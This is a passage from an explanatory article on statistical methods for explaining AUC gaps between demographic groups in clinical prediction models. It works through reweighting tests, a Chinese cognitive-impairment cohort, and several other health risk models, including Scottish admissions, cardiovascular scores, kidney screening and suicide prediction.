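A T of zero is consistent with the variable explaining the difference. These weights can't become extreme, unlike weights that divide by a small chance of membership. But the population includes the group itself, so if half the people with given characteristics belong to the group, T shows only half of the difference between them and everyone else with those characteristics.

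Pfohl and colleagues checked the theory with simulated data. For each kind of difference between groups, they generated 70,000 people with one numerical characteristic, trained a model on 50,000 of them and tested it on the other 20,000. For covariate shift, the characteristic averaged −2 in one group and 0 in the other, and was related to risk in the same way in both. For label shift, the base rates were 10% and 50%. They added a seventh case, in which the characteristic differed so much between groups that one could almost tell a person's group from it.

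The results generally agreed with the theory. For models that did not use group membership, reweighting by the characteristic removed the gaps only under covariate shift and in the seventh case. Reweighting by the outcome removed the gaps only under label shift, and only if the model did not use group membership. The pattern was the same for the AUC, error rates and several other measures. Using group membership improved the models overall except under covariate shift and in the seventh case, though one error rate often fell while the other rose.

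The simulations are a check that the method works when the answer is known. Each dataset was built to follow one of the assumptions, so the simulations can't show which assumption holds for a real group.

### Income and health insurance in the US census survey

For real data, Pfohl and colleagues used California records from 2013 to 2018 from the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. One task was to use characteristics such as age, education, occupation and hours worked to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year. The other was to predict whether a person aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance.

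| Group | People in the income task | Base rate, income above $50,000 | People in the insurance task | Base rate, public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 151,163 | 44.9% | 104,642 | 28.6% |
| Black | 40,764 | 32.7% | 41,090 | 50.7% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20.0% | 317,534 | 39.3% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37.4% | 20,734 | 32.3% |
| White | 412,572 | 50.4% | 236,842 | 29.9% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30.4% | 8,590 | 39.7% |

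People's characteristics explained more of the performance differences for income than for insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the model improved the income predictions only slightly, but it improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group. Reweighting by the other characteristics did not generally remove the differences for insurance. People with the same recorded characteristics evidently had different chances of having public insurance depending on their group.

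Base rates differed more for income (30 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups) than for insurance (22 points). So a larger difference in base rates doesn't necessarily mean that characteristics will explain less of a performance gap.

One result in the income task looks more like a fault in the model. The same score corresponded to a different risk for the small "Other" group, which combines American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. Adding race and ethnicity as a predictor did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the combined model may have fitted the "Other" group poorly because the group made up so little of the data.

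Explaining a gap by people's characteristics also doesn't make it fair. Occupation and education help explain differences in how well a model predicts income, but unequal opportunities may have shaped both characteristics. Pfohl and colleagues leave open whether it is right to control for such characteristics.

### Faults that reweighting can miss

Suppose a hospital trains a model mostly on young patients, and it ranks old patients badly. The model will then have a low AUC in a group with many old members. If it works equally badly for old people in every group, reweighting by age will completely remove the AUC gap between groups, and an analyst will attribute the gap to age. Yet the gap might have been much smaller if the model had been trained on more data from old patients. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Under covariate shift, a very poor model that doesn't use group membership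 passes the test just as the best possible model does.

Reweighting by the score has a different weakness. It amounts to testing whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. A model that gives everyone their group's base rate passes this test, although it can't rank anyone within a group. The deliberately discriminatory jail policy described earlier, which ignored white defendants' prior arrests, also passes. The model-based AUC has the same weakness, because it is calculated from the spread of the predicted risks, whatever caused that spread. If someone has discarded useful information about a group, the remaining calibrated scores will have a narrow spread, and the observed and model-based AUCs will still match.

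The test is also weak when characteristics nearly reveal group membership. Almost everyone with the relevant characteristics then belongs to the group, so the reweighted population is nearly the group itself, and T will be near zero whatever causes the gap.

All of these methods assume that the data represent the people the model will be used on. Pfohl and colleagues examined what happens when the chance of appearing in the data depends on the outcome. In one simulation, the data included 80% of the people without the outcome in each group, but only 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. A person with a true risk of 20% would then appear to have a risk of about 14% in the first group and 7% in the second. A model trained on these data would look well calibrated in both groups when tested on similar data, but it would underestimate risk in the real population, and by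 more in the second group. Detecting the error would require outside knowledge of who is missing from the data.

Refitting the model and adding predictors that might distinguish the group's members are therefore still useful after a reweighting test has "explained" a gap. If neither raises the group's AUC, it becomes more plausible that its members really are hard to rank.

### How much AUCs vary anyway

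A gap between groups may also be too small or too unstable to need an elaborate explanation. In *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) simulated 40 hospitals with 200 patients each, about 15% of whom had the outcome. Chance alone made a hospital's AUC vary with an average standard deviation of 0.048. The measured AUCs of two groups of that size would therefore differ by more than 0.13 about one time in 20, even if their true AUCs were the same.

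The paper offers an estimate that varies less. The method first measures how far the model exaggerates or understates differences in risk at each hospital, pulling uncertain results towards the average of all hospitals. It then calculates a model-based AUC from the corrected predictions. This roughly halved the standard deviation, to 0.023, but made the hospitals look more alike than they were. The estimate was on average 0.051 too high for the hospital with the lowest true AUC (0.664) and 0.033 too low for the one with the highest (0.803). That trade-off may be worthwhile for estimating hospitals in general, but auditors looking for the worst-served group should be wary of it.

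Larger samples remove this noise but not the differences between settings. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,603 tests on new patients of 469 models that predict outcomes in cardiovascular disease. After allowing for chance, a model's AUC varied between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.055 on average. Even with a standard deviation of 0.05, a model's AUC in the next setting could easily be 0.1 higher or lower than expected, however many tests it has already had. Half of the models had been tested no more than twice, and standard methods greatly understated the uncertainty for models with fewer than five tests.

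Newer systems seem no more stable. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review of 34 reports, found an average AUC of 0.913, but the AUC expected in a new setting ranged from 0.660 to 0.983. This is a looser comparison, because the reports covered different models and definitions of sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that models from Epic, a hospital record software company, had highly variable AUCs that were lower than Epic's own figures.

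The 0.055 includes differences in standards of care and in how researchers define predictors. Two groups in the same hospital share much of the same care and definitions, so these figures are not a margin of error for a gap within one study. A gap of 0.05 between men and women in one large dataset may be real there. But comparing men's AUC in one study with women's in another would provide very little evidence of a difference between them, and even a well-measured gap may shrink or reverse elsewhere. A gap that recurs in the same direction across several settings is better evidence of a lasting difference between the groups than a larger gap found once.

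## A Chinese cohort: sex, rural or urban residence, and education

Three models of cognitive decline ranked people's risk more accurately among women, rural people and people without schooling than among men, urban people and the educated. Sakal and colleagues' explanation was that, in the first three groups, people who became impaired differed more from those who did not, and the models had more cases to learn from. The published figures can be used to test both reasons, at least roughly, and to check whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce.

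### The study and its results

Sakal and colleagues used data from the Chinese Longitudinal Healthy Longevity Survey (CLHLS), which covers 23 provinces. They took 4,047 people aged 60 or over who were not cognitively impaired in 2011 and predicted which of them would be impaired in 2014. They defined impairment as a low score on the Mini Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory, orientation, calculation and language. By 2014, 337 had become impaired.

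The researchers sorted possible predictors into nine groups and fitted a separate model to each. Demographics (age, sex, schooling, income, marital status and residence) had the highest AUC, at 0.78. The separate parts of the 2011 MMSE reached 0.72, everyday tasks such as shopping and cooking 0.71, and hobbies and social activities 0.67. The other five groups (diet, psychological factors, exercise and sleep, basic self-care, and chronic diseases) had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.59.

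They also rebuilt three published models. One, from *A Risk Prediction Model Based on Machine Learning for Cognitive Impairment* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, 2021), has only four predictors: age, marital status, ability to do everyday tasks and the earlier MMSE score. The other two, from 2020 and 2022, have eight and nine. Only age and the MMSE score appear in all three.

Sakal and colleagues used 10-fold cross-validation so that they never tested a model on the people used to fit it. They divided the cohort into ten parts, fitted each model on nine of them and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. They ran the whole procedure 20 times with new divisions, which gave 200 AUCs for each model and group, and reported the averages.

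| Predictors | Men | Women | Urban | Rural | Some schooling | No schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Cognitive tests | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Four-predictor model | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Eight-predictor model | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Nine-predictor model | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

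The gap between men and women is 0.09 for demographics alone and 0.04 or 0.05 for the published models. Those models improved on demographics by 0.05 or 0.06 among men, but by only 0.01 among women. Demographics are therefore less informative about men, but test scores and daily functioning make up for some of the difference.

The three models rank the same people, largely by the same two predictors, so the last three rows of the table are closer to one result than to three. This makes the appearance of the gaps in all three models, which Sakal and colleagues stress, weaker support than it sounds.

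### Base rates by sex and residence

The base rate, the share of people who became impaired, was 6.4% among men (130 of 2,037) and 10.3% among women (207 of 2,010). It was 8.9% in rural areas, 8.6% in cities and 7.2% in towns, or 7.7% for cities and towns together. Sakal and colleagues say that impairment was also more common among people without schooling, but give no counts.

The difference in base rates alone would push the gap between men and women the other way. If the four-predictor model were calibrated within each sex, women's risks would have to be much more widely spread than men's. The identity for calibrated scores would imply an average difference of about 12 percentage points between the risks of two random women, and about 6.5 between those of two random men. If the average difference for women were also 6.5 points, their base rate of 10.3% would give them an AUC of only 0.67.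 The base rates of rural and urban residents are so close that they can hardly account for the gap of 0.06 in the demographic model.

These base rates also depend on how researchers define and record impairment. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A prediction model of cognitive impairment risk in elderly illiterate Chinese women*, used the same two survey waves and the same cut-off that Sakal and colleagues used for people without schooling. They found that 460 of 1,864 illiterate women became impaired (a base rate of 24.7%), which is more cases than Sakal and colleagues found in their whole cohort.

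Neither chance nor a difference in age can explain this, since the illiterate women in one study should mostly have been eligible for the other. One possible cause is that Sakal and colleagues recorded "I don't know" as missing data. People whose memory is failing presumably give that answer more often. If the cohort left out people with incomplete tests in 2014, it lost some of the clearest cases, and including them could change the AUCs.

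### Whether the gaps could be chance

The published confidence intervals understate the uncertainty, so they don't rule out chance as an explanation for the gap between men and women. For the four-predictor model, they run from 0.77 to 0.78 for men and from 0.81 to 0.83 for women. Sakal and colleagues calculated them from the 200 test-set AUCs, which come from testing the same 4,047 people 20 times. This treats the repeats as new evidence, as if the cohort had about 81,000 members. Running more repeats could make the intervals as narrow as one liked.

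Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, compared pairs of models that were equally good by design, so a valid test should have shown a difference no more than 5% of the time. Standard tests that treat the parts of a cross-validation as independent showed one about 19% of the time after a single round and 77% after 30 rounds. Of 210 studies in prominent journals, 97% had used tests of this kind. The paper compared models, but treating the parts as independent is the same mistake when comparing groups of people.

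A better guide is the standard error that Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give for an AUC. If A is the AUC, n₁ the number of people with the outcome and n₀ the number without it, then

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀).

Q₁ is the chance that two random people with the outcome both score higher than one random person without it. Q₂ is the chance that one random person with the outcome scores higher than two random people without it. These terms are needed because each person appears in many pairs. The men in the cohort form nearly 248,000 pairs but include only 130 cases, and one case with an unusually low score can be ranked wrongly in up to 1,907 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error for men would be below 0.001.

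Researchers who have only the AUC and the two counts can use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, a 2026 review of models for heart-valve patients, uses these approximations when a study gives no valid interval. The review does not count variation across repeated cross-validation as a valid interval.

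For the four-predictor model, the formula gives a standard error of 0.025 for men and 0.018 for women. A 95% interval then runs from about 0.72 to 0.82 for men and from 0.78 to 0.86 for women. Hu and colleagues' own interval for their model, 0.781 to 0.846, is of a similar width. Because men and women are separate people, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors:

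| Comparison | AUCs | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, demographics | 0.72 and 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.032 |
| Men and women, four-predictor model | 0.77 and 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Urban and rural, demographics | 0.74 and 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.031 |
| Urban and rural, four-predictor model | 0.78 and 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.030 |

If the model ranked men and women equally well, a gap of 0.05 or more, in one direction or the other, would still turn up about one time in ten. The gap of 0.09 for demographics would turn up only about one time in 200, so it is probably real. The rural advantage is doubtful for the four-predictor model and borderline for demographics. (These figures assume that "urban" covers both cities and towns.)

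Sakal and colleagues do not give the number of cases in each education group, which we would need to repeat the calculation for schooling. Unless the cases split very unevenly, the standard error of the gap between education groups would again be about 0.03. The published models' gaps of 0.06 or 0.07 would then be about twice their standard error. That would suggest a real difference, but with far less certainty than the published intervals, which imply that a difference is nearly certain.

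### Differences between cases and non-cases

Sakal and colleagues support their first explanation with two comparisons. Women who became impaired were on average 11.8 years older than women who did not, while the difference among men was 7.0 years. Among people without schooling, those who later became impaired had scored 2.67 points lower on the MMSE in 2011 than those who did not. Among people with some schooling, the difference was 1.45 points.

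Austin and Steyerberg's formula for two normal distributions gives predicted AUCs from these differences and the standard deviations, which are available only for the whole cohort. The standard deviations for age are 9.8 years among people who became impaired and 8.9 among the rest. For the MMSE, they are 3.6 and 2.6 points. The observed AUCs below come from the demographic model for age and the cognitive-test model for the MMSE.

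| Group and measure | Difference between cases and non-cases | Predicted AUC | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, age | 10.1 years | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Women, age | 11.8 years | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Men, age | 7.0 years | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Everyone, MMSE | 2.6 points | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| No schooling, MMSE | 2.67 points | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Some schooling, MMSE | 1.45 points | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The match is surprisingly good for such a crude method. The demographic model uses five predictors besides age, and MMSE scores bunch near the top of the scale, far from a bell curve. Some of the agreement must be luck. Still, it suggests that age provides most of the demographic model's predictive power, and that the differences Sakal and colleagues point to are large enough to produce the gaps.

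This explanation comes close to restating the result, though. If the score depends mainly on age, a smaller age difference among men and a lower AUC among men are almost the same fact. The smaller age difference still needs to be explained.

### Age spread among men and women

Because the difference between the averages is βσ² when cases and non-cases have the same standard deviation, a smaller difference among men could mean that age matters less to their risk (a smaller β) or that they are closer together in age (a smaller σ). The two possibilities look alike in the averages, but they imply different AUCs:

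| | σ (years) | β (per year) | Age difference | Predicted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9.4 | 0.135 | 11.8 years | 0.81 |
| Men, if age matters less to their risk | 9.4 | 0.080 | 7.0 years | 0.70 |
| Men, if they are closer together in age | 7.2 | 0.135 | 7.0 years | 0.75 |

The observed 0.72 lies between the two predictions for men, but its standard error of about 0.026 is too large to show which prediction is more accurate. Sakal and colleagues do not report the spread of age for each sex, but other studies of the same survey do.

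*Hearing loss and cognitive function among Chinese older adults* (Gao, Armstrong and colleagues, 2020) used the 2011 wave. The standard deviation of age in its sample was 10.06 years among men and 11.37 among women. *The association of healthy behaviors with cognitive health expectancy* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used people who joined the survey over a longer period. Among those free of impairment at the start, the standard deviation was 10.6 years for men and 11.8 for women. Men's ages were therefore 10% to 12% less spread out than women's in both samples. They would have to be 23% less spread out to explain all of the smaller age difference among men.

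If the spread of ages differed between men and women in Sakal and colleagues' cohort by the same proportion as in Gao and colleagues' sample, the standard deviations would be about 8.8 years for men and 9.9 for women. The formula then predicts AUCs of 0.71 for men and 0.80 for women, a gap almost equal to the observed one. Narrowing the women's spread to match the men's, with β unchanged, lowers the AUC from 0.80 to 0.77, and the weaker effect of age in men lowers it to 0.71. Reversing the steps, or using Hou and colleagues' figures, changes the split a little. By these estimates, risk spread accounts for a quarter to a third of the gap between men and women in the demographic model. The estimate is rough because neither of the other samples matches the cohort exactly. For instance, people in Gao and colleagues' sample were about five years older on average, and some were already impaired.

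Case mix may also explain some of the rest of the gap, because risk does not rise evenly with age. Among the illiterate women Chen and colleagues studied, 7% of those in their sixties became impaired over three years, compared with 9% of those in their seventies, 22% of those in their eighties and 49% of those aged 90 or over. The odds rose by about 30% between the first two age bands, although the first had only seven cases, and roughly tripled at each later step. Women in Gao and colleagues' sample were four years older than men on average, so more of them were at ages where risk rises steeply. If men's risk follows a similar curve, age would appear to matter less for men because they are younger, even if ageing affects men's and women's minds in the same way. Case mix would then account for more than a third of the gap.

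Deaths could also contribute. Of the 9,765 people interviewed in 2011, 2,879 had died by the 2014 survey and 820 were lost to follow-up. The people Gao and colleagues excluded for these reasons were 91 years old on average. Hou and colleagues estimate that men of 85 have fewer years left than women of the same age with similar habits. A larger share of the oldest men than of the oldest women would then die before they could be retested, which would narrow the age range of the remaining men. If the men who died were also the most likely to become impaired, their deaths would weaken the apparent effect of age.

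The survey's design also affects the age spread. According to *Mediation analysis of leisure activities*, CLHLS researchers interviewed almost all the centenarians on their starting lists. For each one, they then chose nearby people in their eighties and nineties, aiming for comparable numbers of men and women at those ages. An ordinary older population has far fewer people over 90. These models should have lower AUCs in a clinic whose patients are mostly in their sixties and seventies, for women as well as men.

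### Eligibility rules and the range of test scores

Part of the narrow spread for schooling comes from the study's entry rules. People with more schooling tend to score higher on the MMSE, so Sakal and colleagues used a different cut-off for each level of education. Anyone who scored below their cut-off in 2011 counted as already impaired and could not join the cohort.

| Schooling | Lowest score allowed in 2011 | Range of possible scores | Standard deviation if scores were evenly spread |
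|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 to 30 | 3.7 |
| 1 to 6 years | 21 | 21 to 30 | 2.9 |
| More than 6 years | 25 | 25 to 30 | 1.7 |

This is the same range restriction that affects employers' ability tests. The cut-offs are sensible for deciding who is impaired, and other studies of the survey use them, including *More cognitive gains from social activity in the oldest-old*. But they leave a person with more than six years of schooling only six possible scores, so the MMSE can do little to separate those who will decline from those who won't.

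If the MMSE had the same β in both groups, the smaller difference between cases and non-cases among people with schooling (1.45 points instead of 2.67) would mean that their scores were about a quarter less spread out. The cut-offs could easily produce that. The predicted AUC would fall from 0.73 to 0.67, most of the way to the observed 0.64. But scores are not evenly spread. Most people in Hu and colleagues' sample scored over 28, so raising the lowest permitted score removes fewer people than you might expect from the table. Without the standard deviation for each level of schooling, we can't tell how much of the gap the cut-offs explain.

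The same cut-offs define who counts as impaired in 2014, which may weaken the link between the earlier score and the outcome. A person with five years of schooling who scores 24 in 2011 must drop four points to count as impaired, while a person with nine years who scores 26 must drop only two. Sakal and colleagues put both in the group with "some education", so within that group the person with the higher score may be closer to their cut-off. This problem can't arise among people without schooling, who all have the same cut-off.

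One could test this by repeating the analysis with a single cut-off for everyone, such as the 18 that Hu and colleagues used when they developed the four-predictor model. If the different cut-offs caused the gap between education levels, the gap should shrink. The result would be imprecise, though, because few educated people would score below 18.

The rules also link the schooling gap to the sex gap. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 77% of unimpaired women had no formal education, compared with 33% of unimpaired men. Only 5% of these women had at least seven years of schooling and would have faced the strictest cut-off, compared with 19% of these men. Men may therefore be harder to rank partly because more of them went to school, or educated people may be harder to rank partly because more of them are men. AUCs for unschooled men and educated women would help separate the effects of sex and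 schooling, but Sakal and colleagues compare only one characteristic at a time.

### More cases to learn from

The paper's second explanation is that more of the cases came from women, rural people and people without schooling. Women, for example, made up 61% of those who became impaired. Fitting one model to everyone may then produce weights that work better for women than for men.

This can't explain much of the gap in the demographic model if most of its predictive power comes from age. More cases would make the weight on age more precise, but changing the weight on a single predictor doesn't change anyone's rank. The predicted AUCs for men and women use only the means and standard deviations of age, with no fitted model, and they come close to the observed AUCs.

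Other results in the study also count against a shortage of cases as the main explanation, since a shortage should make every group of predictors do worse for men and for people with schooling. Diet did better for men (AUC 0.61) than for women (0.57), and exercise and sleep did better for people with schooling (0.61) than for those without (0.54). These are weak predictors, and the differences may be partly due to chance.

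Cases were not especially scarce either. Sakal and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed 213 cases for their largest set of predictors, which had 24, and each fitting used about 300. A model with four predictors needs fewer. Men may still need different weights, for instance less on age and more on test scores, and the fitting may not have shown this because most cases were women.

### Separate models for each group

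Sakal and colleagues conclude that China needs separate models for particular groups to make risk assessments equally accurate. Separate models would help if the shared weights are wrong for men or educated people, but they can't make a group's members differ more in age or widen the range of scores on a test that nearly everyone passes. A model for men would also be trained on only 130 cases, well short of the 213 the researchers wanted for their largest set of predictors, and by their own second explanation it should therefore perform worse.

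They also say that nobody had yet developed such a model in China, but Chen and colleagues had published one for illiterate women 11 months earlier. Its AUC was 0.803 on women from the same survey waves who were held out of training, and 0.740 on women from later waves. In Sakal and colleagues' cohort, the general models reached 0.82 among women and 0.81 or 0.82 among people without schooling. The comparison is loose because the two studies recorded very different rates of impairment, but it gives no sign that specialised weights improve ranking. It also concerns women without schooling, whom the general models already seem to rank best.

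New measurements are more promising for the groups with lower AUCs. For example, a harder cognitive test might separate educated people who now all score between 28 and 30.

Sakal and colleagues did not calculate the model-based or refitted AUCs for each group. These would be worth calculating before anyone builds separate models, because they would help show whether men's lower AUC comes from a narrower risk spread or from shared weights that a separate model could correct. Neither calculation would require a new study, since the survey data and their code are available to other researchers.

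## Other health risk models, and gaps that risk spread does not explain

Some studies that compare AUCs between groups are far larger than the Chinese cohort study, so chance explains little of the gaps they report. But most do not report each group's model-based AUC, so readers cannot tell directly how much of a gap comes from risk spread. The published figures still allow some rough tests.

### Unpredictable emergencies in Scotland

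SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of the population, using age, sex, neighbourhood deprivation, prescriptions and hospital records. Family doctors use it to decide whom to help before a crisis. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, tested the version in use since 2012 on 4.3 million people. They counted either an emergency admission or a death within the year as the outcome.

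The overall AUC was 0.77, and most groups were close to it:

| Groups compared | AUCs |
|---|---|
| Over 65 and under 25 | 0.76 and 0.71 |
| Women and men | 0.78 and 0.77 |
| Most and least deprived fifths | 0.77 and 0.77 |
| Urban and rural | 0.78 and 0.76 |
| Mainland and islands | 0.77 and 0.78 |
| White and non-white | 0.71 and 0.70 |

(The preprint's text describes ranking as slightly better for rural than for urban residents, but its plotted figures show the opposite.)

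The largest gap is between old and young. A narrower range of ages can't explain it, because the standard deviation of age was 7.2 years among the over-65s and 7.5 among the under-25s. The base rate was higher among the over-65s, which by itself would lower their AUC. Thoma and colleagues measured the spread of predicted risk by plotting the full distribution of scores in each group, but they did not calculate the AUC those distributions implied.

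The researchers' own explanation is that some causes of admission are harder to predict than others. They looked at people who had an emergency admission or died despite a score below 10%. Accidents, assaults, self-harm and other external causes were over-represented among these people in several groups, including men and the under-25s. Respiratory illness was under-represented, especially among the over-65s, which suggests that past records predict it fairly well.

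An invented example shows how accidents could lower an AUC. The earlier Group A, with risks of 2% and 18%, had an AUC of 0.72. Suppose these are risks of illness, and accidents add 5 percentage points to everyone's risk. The average difference in risk is still 8 points, but the base rate rises from 10% to 15% and the AUC falls to 0.66, even though the score ranks people by illness as well as before. Recalculating SPARRA's AUCs without external causes would show how much of the age gap those causes explain.

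The ethnicity figures are odd because the AUC is much lower for both white and non-white people than for the whole population. About 11% of people had no recorded ethnicity, and their average age was 62, compared with 41 for white people and 39 for non-white people. Leaving out those with no recorded ethnicity removes many older people and probably narrows the risk spread.

The records may also have distorted who was included. Some ethnicity data came from hospital records, so an admission could itself cause someone's ethnicity to be recorded. Healthy people with low scores would then be more likely to appear in either ethnic group if they later had an emergency, which would lower both AUCs and explain why SPARRA seemed to underestimate risk in both groups. The classification also looks doubtful, because a quarter of the people with a recorded ethnicity were "non-white", compared with about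 4% of Scotland's population in the 2011 census. These AUCs are therefore weak evidence of how well SPARRA works for ethnic minorities.

### Heart-risk scores at older ages

SPARRA ranked older people better than younger ones, but two widely used heart-risk scores rank younger people better. CHARGE-AF predicts the five-year risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes stroke more likely. The Pooled Cohort Equations, the predecessor of PREVENT, predict the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues, 2022) tested both scores in three datasets. The largest, a collection of US health records called Explorys, covers 21.8 million people. Of these, 4.75 million had the data needed for CHARGE-AF and 3.66 million had the data needed for the Pooled Cohort Equations.

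In Explorys, the concordance index for CHARGE-AF fell from 0.72 among people aged 45 to 54 to 0.57 among those aged 85 to 90. For the Pooled Cohort Equations, it fell from 0.66 among white women in their forties to 0.58 among those in their seventies. Ranking also worsened with age in the other two datasets.

Kartoun and colleagues found that each outcome became more common with age. They did not measure risk spread, but they suggest that older people may differ less in risk. They also point out that dividing people by a strong predictor lowers the AUC, as in the care home example. This affects every age band, so it explains only a little of the decline from one band to the next. It explains that little because the oldest band is narrower than the others.

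The published figures allow a rough test of the suggestion about risk spread. For CHARGE-AF, the hazard ratio for each standard deviation of the score was 3.40 in the youngest group and 1.53 in the oldest. The calibration slopes were 1.22 and 0.42. These slopes are the natural logarithms of the hazard ratios, and the same is true of their confidence intervals, which should happen only if the score has a standard deviation of exactly 1. The researchers probably rescaled the score before calculating the slopes, so the slopes can't be compared with the ideal value of 1.

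The slopes can still be compared if the rescaling was the same for every age group. In that case β, the effect of a given difference in score, was 65% lower in the oldest group than in the youngest, and Austin and Steyerberg's formula implies that the scores were 18% less spread out. The narrower spread would account for between a tenth and a quarter of the drop in the concordance index, depending on the order of the steps. Most of the drop would come from the predictors being less informative about old people.

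If the researchers instead rescaled each age group separately, we can't tell from the slopes whether the effect is weaker or the spread is narrower. But the formula would then predict values of 0.81 and 0.62, well above the observed 0.72 and 0.57, so it seems more likely that they used the same scale for all age groups.

CHARGE-AF's AUC also gives little indication of its error rates at a threshold. The model ranked risk more accurately among women than among men. But among people aged 65 to 74 in Explorys, a 5% threshold flagged a smaller share of the women who developed atrial fibrillation than of the men who did, by 31 percentage points. Among those who did not develop it, the share wrongly flagged was 33 points lower for women. The score does not include sex, but it includes height and weight, which tend to give women lower scores. Checking calibration within each sex and age group would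 show whether women's scores are too low.

### Kidney disease without the usual risk factors

A study in Amsterdam gives clearer evidence of a gap that has little to do with base rates or the mix of people. International guidelines recommend screening for chronic kidney disease in people with high blood pressure, diabetes or cardiovascular disease, among other criteria. *Performance of Current Chronic Kidney Disease Screening Criteria in Women and Men* (Vosters, Stel and colleagues, 2025) tested these three criteria on 12,384 women and 9,046 men aged 18 to 70 from six ethnic groups. A model using the three conditions had an AUC of 0.75 for men (95% interval 0.73 to 0.77) and 0.64 for women (0.62 to 0.66).

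Men and women had similar base rates, and similar shares qualified for screening. The last two rows of the table follow from the others.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Have kidney disease | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Qualify for screening | 48.5% | 43.4% |
| Qualify, among those with the disease | 84.2% | 66.3% |
| Qualify, among those without it | 46.4% | 41.9% |
| Risk of disease among those who qualify | about 10% | about 10% |
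| Risk of disease among those who do not | 1.7% | 3.8% |

The risk is almost the same for men and women who qualify. But among people with none of the three conditions, women's risk is more than twice men's, and the screening rule misses all of these women. One in three women with kidney disease has none of the three conditions, compared with about one in six men with the disease.

As a yes-or-no score, the rule has an AUC of 0.69 for men and 0.62 for women. If women qualified at the same rate as men, and their risks with and without the conditions stayed the same, their AUC would still be 0.62, so the difference in how many people qualify explains none of the gap. Women's risks are less spread out only in that the three conditions separate high-risk from low-risk women less well.

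A separate model for women would not help much either, because Vosters and colleagues had already fitted the model separately for each sex. Adding obesity and low education hardly changed the AUCs, and a genetic score and high-risk occupations did not improve the models. The researchers suggest looking at factors specific to women, such as pregnancy and menopause.

The definition of kidney disease may also contribute. It relied partly on the ratio of albumin to creatinine in one urine sample, with the same cut-off for both sexes. People with less muscle excrete less creatinine, which raises the ratio even if their kidneys are healthy. Some women may therefore have counted as having kidney disease when they didn't, and the screening criteria would be unlikely to identify them. Repeating the analysis with separate cut-offs would show whether this matters.

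### A readmission model that passed its audit

A hospital readmission model passed a fairness audit in 2026 although its AUC differed by as much as 0.030 between groups. Pigot and colleagues thought that gaps of 0.030 to 0.069 between Black and White heart transplant recipients needed an explanation, so a gap small enough to pass one audit can still be large enough for other researchers to investigate.

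A small number of cases can also make the result imprecise. Suppose a group has 100 readmissions, a base rate of 15% and an AUC of 0.70, and the comparison group is much larger. The standard error of the gap in AUC between the two groups is then about 0.03, so a measured gap of 0.030 is compatible with no gap or with a gap of 0.09.

Even a precise result would not reveal poor calibration or an incompletely recorded outcome. For example, if a hospital records only its own readmissions, the audit counts patients readmitted elsewhere as not readmitted, and some groups may go elsewhere more often.

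### Suicide prediction

Suicide prediction models show some of the largest reported gaps, which are unusually hard to interpret. By 2021, several US health systems had begun using such models to guide care, according to the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2021). That year, institute researcher Yates Coley and colleagues published what the institute believed was the first test of these methods in separate racial and ethnic groups.

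Coley and colleagues used data on 13,980,570 mental health visits by 1.4 million patients in seven health systems. They trained two models to predict suicide within 90 days of a visit, using half the patients, and tested the models on the other half.

| Group | Visits in the test half | Visits followed by suicide, both halves | Rate per 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,031,135 | 2,134 | 2.65 |
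| Hispanic | 1,664,166 | 392 | 1.18 |
| Black | 578,508 | 65 | 0.56 |
| Asian | 313,011 | 187 | 2.99 |
| No race or ethnicity recorded | 274,702 | 313 | 5.71 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 48,025 | 21 | 2.18 |

One of the models, a logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.828 for White patients (95% interval 0.815 to 0.840). The AUC was 0.640 for patients with no recorded race or ethnicity (0.598 to 0.681) and 0.599 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients (0.513 to 0.686). The other model, a random forest, had a similar pattern.

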